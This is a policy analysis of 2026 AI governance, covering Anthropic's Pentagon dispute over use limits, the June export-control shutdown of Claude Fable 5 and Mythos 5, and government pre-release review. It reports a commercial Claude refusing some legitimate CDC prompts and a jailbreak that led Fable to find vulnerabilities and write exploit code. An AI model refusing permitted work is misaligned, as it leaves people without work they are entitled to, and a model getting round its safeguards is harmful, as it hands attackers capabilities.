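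Contacts between the United States and China became more frequent in 2026. AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported its inclusion, arguing that Chinese models would soon match the American ones that were finding long-hidden software flaws. In September the two presidents agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). They also settled on "super intelligence" as their name for AI in general (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

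Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would limit one military use of AI, but it wouldn't require either country to let the other inspect anything. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, whereas under Plan A the two countries would manage the chip supply together.

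The executive order on advanced AI that Trump signed in June expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. If the US government will not require its own companies to get a licence, it is unlikely to let an international body require one.

The UN has created AI forums, but they have no power over developers. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, was open to all 193 member states, but the United States took part only at working level. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN's 40-member scientific panel assesses evidence, but its chairs chose not to recommend policies because they feared politicising the work.

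The two leading powers are meanwhile building separate groups. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the summer, including Germany and the Netherlands, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. Pax Silica somewhat resembles the coalition MacAskill had in mind in its membership, including the special treatment of Taiwan, but its declaration is not binding and its members have not agreed to train AI together or to stop anyone else from doing so.

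To join a project like MacAskill's, China would have to close its most advanced training programmes in return for a small stake in a body where the United States could block anything. The Soviet Union refused similarly unequal terms in the Baruch Plan in 1946, when it had no atomic bomb. China is in a stronger position, with models only months behind the best American ones on the market. If China stayed out, the project would be an alliance against it, and Chinese leaders would have much the same reasons to race or sabotage the project as they would with an American national one.

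## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which already used Anthropic's model Claude, tried to get Anthropic to give up its say over two uses of the model: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that kill without a human making the decision. The Pentagon did not ask to own the company or its research. Anthropic refused to give up its say, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

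The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Most of the facts in the order were undisputed.

### The demand and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility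 clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Private control had therefore excluded only two kinds of military use.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials now wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March.

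Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on engineering grounds and to mass surveillance mainly on legal grounds. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection gets weaker as models improve. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main concern about surveillance was that AI makes possible forms of it that, he wrote, "existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts working by hand could follow only a few of the people in those records, whereas a model could assemble a profile of each one, so the legal objection gets stronger as models improve.

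### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, while invoking the Act implied that the military could not do without it.

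Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. Anthropic accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said the two uses had never been in its contracts and should not be added now. DW quoted Amodei as calling mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values".

Trump posted his order the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed. He gave departments that depended on Claude six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. The personnel office blocked Claude that day, the Treasury dropped it the following week, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons issued stop-work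 orders.

Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. In the assessment, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the company's terms amounted to an operational veto, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. The morning after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

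More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two laws, two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had designated the company under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

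| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Lin) | Federal appeals court (Henderson, Katsas, Rao) |
| Statute | Section 3252, on purchases for the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
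| Can openly insisting on limits make a supplier a risk? | No | Yes |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Congress had meant covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier arguing openly over contract terms did not qualify. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The regulations assigned the risk assessment to the department's intelligence chief, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

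During the lawsuit, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could see, change or switch off a copy of Claude running on the department's systems, after Anthropic showed that it could not. Officials then said that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but the department tests each version before using it and decides when to install it. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that it had also violated Anthropic's right to notice and a chance to respond. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes the resulting ban on enforcing the measures as permanent.

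The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude, refusing in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. The judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

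They formed the majority in September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that they found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

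The majority identified a real problem, since a commander can reasonably decline to rely on a model that might refuse a task halfway through an operation. But the department could have dealt with that by buying a different model, which Lin's ruling leaves it free to do. Concern about reliability does little to explain the department's further measures, least of all the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

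Lin's decision was still in force after the appeals court ruled, so civilian agencies could use Claude while the Pentagon could exclude it under the 2018 act. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

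Neither court has required the Pentagon to accept a company's terms. Lin's free-speech ruling protects Anthropic's public criticism, so a company that refused the same terms without speaking publicly would have to rely on her reading of section 3252 and on its right to a fair procedure. The Pentagon has already won under the other statute.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said the agreement respected limits much like Anthropic's: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

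The clauses OpenAI published on 28 February restricted the department less than that summary suggests. They allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The main policy, a Pentagon directive last revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. A defence secretary can rewrite it, though OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed. On surveillance, the clauses mostly listed existing laws and required the department to obey them, which did not answer Amodei's objection that these laws leave a gap.

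After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. The new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically covered personal data bought from brokers. The department also confirmed its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the service without a further agreement. Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

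The amendment closed much of the gap on surveillance. The word "intentional" still matters because agencies that target foreigners routinely collect Americans' communications too and treat this as incidental. The contract still left limits on weapons to law and department policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a separate ban until the technology was reliable.

OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters, and involve employees with security clearances. Anthropic's contract had stronger wording, but the company had no way to monitor what the Pentagon did. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon allowed OpenAI a continuing technical role much like the one it accused Anthropic of having.

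In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what the company and the department said about it "straight up lies", according to Lin's order. He was attacking a competitor on the day it took his customer, and Anthropic later published his apology for the post. There is still a reason to doubt such filters. A filter that receives a request to summarise a thousand people's movements may not be able to determine whether those people are Americans, how the agency got the data, or whether a human will check the result before anyone acts on it.

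Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work until she resigned in March, was a less self-interested critic. She supported using AI for national security, but thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got.

Altman told his staff on 3 March that operational decisions belonged to the military and that OpenAI employees did not get to choose which strikes they approved of. In a statement in early March, Anthropic also called operational decisions "the role of the military" and described its two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. The companies therefore agreed that a supplier should not approve or reject particular missions, but differed on whether it may rule out a whole category of missions that the law allows.

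That distinction can be hard to keep. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told him the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but a company that considers such requests is deciding about individual operations, and an officer waiting for an answer could fairly call that a veto. A ban with no exceptions would have kept Anthropic further from the chain of command.

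### Who should decide on lawful uses

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The argument is persuasive even for people who dislike how he used it. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, courts interpret them, and commanders answer for what their troops do. If every supplier added its own rules, the military's options would depend on whose software it had bought, and a few executives would be making defence policy.

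Thayer (2026) makes a careful version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by saying "national security", and accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking on critical work and then reserving control over lawful uses, because the military cannot make plans that depend on such a supplier.

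However, a supplier that declines to sell is not making policy. Anthropic's limits applied only to its own product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Manufacturers also tell customers what their products cannot safely do, as when an aircraft maker refuses to certify a plane for a load it might not be able to carry. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was similar, and the people who built Claude were well placed to know its weaknesses.

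The surveillance limit is harder to defend in this way, because Anthropic was objecting to something Claude could do well. The company's case here depends on the word "lawful", because in practice the executive branch decides first what the law permits, often in secret. From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a reading of the Patriot Act that officials and a secret court accepted. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court rejected that reading in 2015. An "all lawful uses" clause would have covered the programme for years, because the NSA believed it was lawful.

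Elected officials have the strongest claim to decide how the military uses AI when a legislature has debated a use and permitted it, and a weaker claim when the law is silent because nobody foresaw the technology. That silence gives a company good reason to withhold its own product while Congress decides, and to say publicly why, but it doesn't give the company authority to set the rule for everyone. The government's retaliation also matters because few outsiders know how the military uses AI on classified systems, so suppliers are among the few who can warn voters that a law is out of date. Officials who punish such warnings weaken the accountability that their own claim depends on.

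Anthropic's limits also protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and the company had agreed to foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations. That is defensible for an American company supplying the American government, but a developer would owe the world much more if its system were transformative. Foreigners got no more protection from OpenAI's contract or the terms the Pentagon demanded.

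The argument that a supplier may refuse also depends on competition. Hegseth could replace Claude within months, so Anthropic's refusal left the government's policy intact. If one company had a transformative system and no competitor was close, its refusal would decide what the state could do, and the charge that unelected executives held a veto would be accurate. But "all lawful uses" would also be far more dangerous with such a system, because it could do things that are legal only because legislators never imagined them. Both sides' positions become harder to defend as the technology gets more powerful, which is a strong reason for Congress to write the limits before such a system exists.

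### What the safeguards are worth

Scientific American asked in February whether a company could maintain its ethical limits once its models were running inside classified military networks. The limits on Claude Gov's use existed only in a contract. Lin's order records that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with the model. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only if someone leaked it or an official told the company.

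The limits still had some value, since the Pentagon is unlikely to have fought for months to remove a clause it felt free to ignore. Government lawyers read contracts, and an officer who doubts an order can cite one. Such a clause is least effective against people who do not intend to obey the law, and secrecy makes them harder to catch.

Limits trained into a model remain when its weights are copied elsewhere. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The incident shows that trained limits can restrain a government customer without anyone enforcing them, but they can also block legitimate work. They would be weak protection against a determined state that held the weights, because its engineers could retrain the model to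 comply. Filters on the developer's servers are harder to remove, but they stop working if the state moves the model to its own computers.

The right to withdraw has limited use because a copy of Claude on the department's systems keeps working whatever Anthropic does. The company's main power is to withhold the next version, which matters a lot while each model is soon out of date. That power would shrink if the state had a system able to do AI research, since the state could then build the successor itself.

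Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the department during a phase-out of up to six months, and Trump threatened prosecution if the company did not help. The phase-out was short because other suppliers were ready. If the armed forces had spent years rebuilding their intelligence analysis and logistics around a single model, the developer's threat to leave would be much more serious, and the state would have much stronger reasons to prevent that. The administration's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which it did not carry out, was an early sign of the state's willingness to compel a developer.

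Anthropic regained some influence because it had a new model that officials wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a general-purpose model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and a programme to deploy it for defensive security work. By mid-month Amodei was holding talks with senior White House officials that both sides could treat as productive. News reports cited in Lin's order said the NSA had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then defending its claim that Anthropic was a threat. A useful unreleased model improved the company's standing with officials more than its contract had, but this advantage lasts only until a competitor catches up.

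After a full transfer, a developer would lose nearly all its control over how the government uses the system. It could not withhold the next version, since the government would hold the weights, the computers and the research plans, and it could not run its own filters. The contract might still ban surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the company could not see into the classified systems and would have little to bargain with if officials ignored the ban.

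Refusal would be left mostly to individuals. Researchers could decline to work on a weapon, resign, or report illegal orders to an inspector general or to Congress. Those who stayed as government employees or contractors would be less free to speak publicly than Amodei was in February, because security rules would cover most of what they knew. The scientists at Chicago in 1945 were in a similar position, and their petition did not reach the president in time.

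A developer that wants to rule out particular uses therefore has to do so before it hands anything over, preferably through a statute, which a defence secretary cannot rewrite. It could also ask for an inspector who has access to the classified systems and reports to Congress. Anthropic had neither a statute nor an inspector, and its two limits lasted until the Pentagon no longer wanted them.

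## The June 2026 order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department stopped the company from distributing its two newest models. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter on 12 June 2026, and within five hours every customer in the world had lost access to them. The government did this without owning any of Anthropic, holding the models' weights or running the company's computers.

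### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable was for the general public and refused many cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

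On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies some of its computing power, told the administration that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had gotten Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

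Accounts of Friday differ. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, also cites a source familiar with Anthropic as saying the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously heard of a national security threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company.

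In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

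Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It thought no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw this small, it would stop nearly all new releases.

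### How an export control reached customers in the United States

Export controls let a government require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system under a 2018 law. It usually publishes a list of controlled items and the destinations for which they need a licence. It can also impose a requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The bureau had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

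Under the "deemed export" rule, technology can be exported without leaving the country. An engineer in San Francisco who gives controlled technology to a German colleague has exported it to Germany, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. The rule makes some sense for technical knowledge, because people can take it home. Lutnick's letter applied the rule to Fable and Mythos, so it covered a foreign student using Fable in Boston and many of Anthropic's own researchers.

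It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this exchange a "release" of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau itself had long held that foreigners could use software on American servers without this counting as an export, provided they could not download it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

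The government's best response is probably that enough access to a model can transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. Rozenshtein suggested a second argument, that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they helped to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, and whether they worked was the question in dispute.

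Lutnick's choice of regulation was also odd. The regulation he cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but he applied the order to citizens of every foreign country.

### The terms on which access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks they reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

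Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to allow Mythos back for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on extending Mythos to its other partners, so officials kept some influence over who could use that model even after the legal restriction ended.

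Anthropic also committed to giving government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, supplying staff and computing power for joint research, and helping write a voluntary industry standard. It presented these commitments partly as a continuation of existing work, and no published document makes them a condition of lifting the controls. But Lutnick had mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" when he first relaxed the order, and a company whose main product is switched off is in a weak position to refuse such requests.

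Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Yet the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June made such reviews voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

### The case for stopping the models first

The officials had received a warning from a company with a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, and several others had called too. They could not be sure over a weekend that the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic believed. If it had opened up all of Mythos's abilities, attackers could have used them immediately, and patching the model the following week would not have undone a theft of secrets, whereas Anthropic could win back its customers. When wrongly stopping a model is so much easier to repair than wrongly leaving it running,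 a government has good reason to stop it and investigate afterwards.

One official told Axios, in *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

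A company that earns money from a model may also be slow to see what is wrong with it. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thezvi defended Anthropic but warned that on another occasion a company would probably insist its model was fine and be very wrong. A government that could act only when the developer agreed with its evidence could do nothing in that case. Amodei had accepted this principle shortly before the letter arrived, when he called for a power to block dangerous models.

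The order lasted 18 days and led to a stricter safeguard. As emergency measures go, that is fairly short.

### How good the decision was

The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the size of the danger. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the research. The researchers had asked Fable the kind of question that network defenders normally ask. Anthropic's own tests deserve some caution because the company had much to gain from them, but the government published nothing to contradict them.

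The Commerce Department had the expertise to check the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the department's testing office, later examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI would have given the same opinion of the old safeguards on 12 June, Lutnick could have got a better answer from his own staff than from a day of telephone calls. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked him which evaluators had taken part in the decision and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

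Anthropic received poor notice even if Sacks's account is right. The letter gave it no facts to answer, and officials described different conditions for lifting the order. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, which it could do. Another official wanted to wait until the government had secured its own systems, a condition that Anthropic could not meet by improving its safeguards.

The remedy did not fit the danger either. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the order let Americans keep using Fable while barring hospitals in Britain. The order became a general recall only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones. Lutnick restricted foreigners because export law gave him power over exports, and he had no comparable power to order a recall. The nationality rule also threatened to slow the repair because, as Rozenshtein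 pointed out, it could bar some of the researchers best able to fix the model from using it. Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for permission to use the model.

A better order would have named the behaviour that worried the government, given Anthropic a deadline to block it, and set the restriction to expire on a fixed date unless officials produced evidence for renewing it. If the danger was too urgent for a deadline, officials could have suspended the model for everyone for a few days while independent testers checked the report, though this would have required a different law.

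Suspicion of political motives made all these faults worse. The administration was still fighting Anthropic in court, and Hegseth celebrated the order publicly. Sacks denied any connection. Nobody has shown that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but he gave no reasons and applied no published standard, so that motive was hard to rule out.

No court ruled on whether the decision was lawful. The act of 2018 exempts export controls from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue mainly that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. A future commerce secretary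 could therefore send a similar letter without a court having ruled on the first.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had, though its author supports AI oversight. Bills since introduced in Congress would create a standing power to block models under a defined procedure.

### The effect on allies

Foreign governments and companies lost access without having done anything wrong, because the order applied to them just as it did to a Chinese intelligence agency. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to a preview of Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

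Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI infrastructure as essential as electricity and warned that those who control it can unplug it. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for Europe to depend less on foreign AI. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

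Europe lacks the computing power to replace American models soon, so much of this anger may change little. But countries that expect to lose access have a reason to build their own systems or use Chinese models, some of which anyone can download and American officials cannot switch off. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading and the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

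### The rules on exporting weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which briefly added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the US export control list. The rule would have barred companies from sending these weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. In other countries, only companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could have stored them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

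The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for model weights from the control list, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. No entry on the list now covers weights specifically, so a developer could in principle send them to many countries without a licence, although sanctions and controls on military and intelligence uses still apply.

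That is little reassurance for developers, because there was no enforced rule on weights in June either, and Lutnick needed only a letter to create a licence requirement for two models.

The repeal came in a rule that tightened controls on computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested Singapore as neutral ground for an international AI laboratory. A laboratory there would now need American permission for its advanced chips and potentially for any American model it wanted to run on them.

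### What this means for a transfer abroad

The legal doubts about the June order concern remote use of a model. They are of little help to a developer that wants to hand over the model itself, because the weights are the technology, and sending them abroad is much more clearly an export. A US developer may therefore need its own government's approval to transfer its system to a foreign or international body.

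Moving the body to the United States would not avoid the problem, because letting its foreign engineers or inspectors open the weights in a Californian data centre would probably be a deemed export. Encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several governments, as MacAskill proposed, would not help either, because American export rules treat giving someone a decryption key much like giving them the technology it unlocks. The rules also cover re-exports, so a body that had lawfully received the weights in the Netherlands might need another American licence to copy them to Japan.

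A reasonable argument for this veto is that a transformative system could threaten the country it came from, so a few executives should not be able to send it to an organisation with weak security or to a hostile state. The US government is accountable to at least some of the people at risk, though an international transfer is meant partly to give the others a say. The veto also means that a developer that turned to an international authority because it distrusted the US government would still need that government's permission.

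A licence would be a fragile basis for an international project, because the government could revoke it after a change of president or a quarrel over policy. Revocation could cut the project off from new versions, repairs and the American staff who understood the system, though it would not bring back weights already abroad. A treaty backed by a statute would be safer, especially if it authorised later transfers and specified who could suspend them. Arranging this takes time, so the developer would have to involve its government well before there was a system to hand over.

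Other host states can do the same. In 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. A project that pooled the best American and Chinese models would need both governments' permission before either country's companies could contribute their weights.

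## Partial transfers in 2026: early access, government shares and power to block release

A developer can give a government a few rights over its models and keep running the company. In 2026 American officials, legislators and executives considered three such arrangements. The government could examine new models before release, own shares in the companies that make them, or hold a legal power to block dangerous models. By early December, at least some companies were giving the government early access. Government ownership had gone no further than reported talks and a proposed tax, and Congress had several bills on blocking models but had passed none.

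### Early access under the June order

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). National security agencies can also get early access to models that are especially good at cyber operations. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. On paper, a company could therefore release a model that did badly in the tests.

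A week earlier, Trump had pulled the order at the last minute. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credits its revival to Treasury Secretary Bessent, the White House chief of staff and the national cyber director, who overcame opposition from Sacks. OpenAI confirmed that it would comply. Anthropic, whose newest models the Commerce Department had shut down that month, promised government testers earlier access. The administration reportedly finished the detailed rules in early August but declined to publish them, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which results count as a failure, or whether officials apply the same test to every company.

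The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gives some idea of what happens when officials are not ready. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

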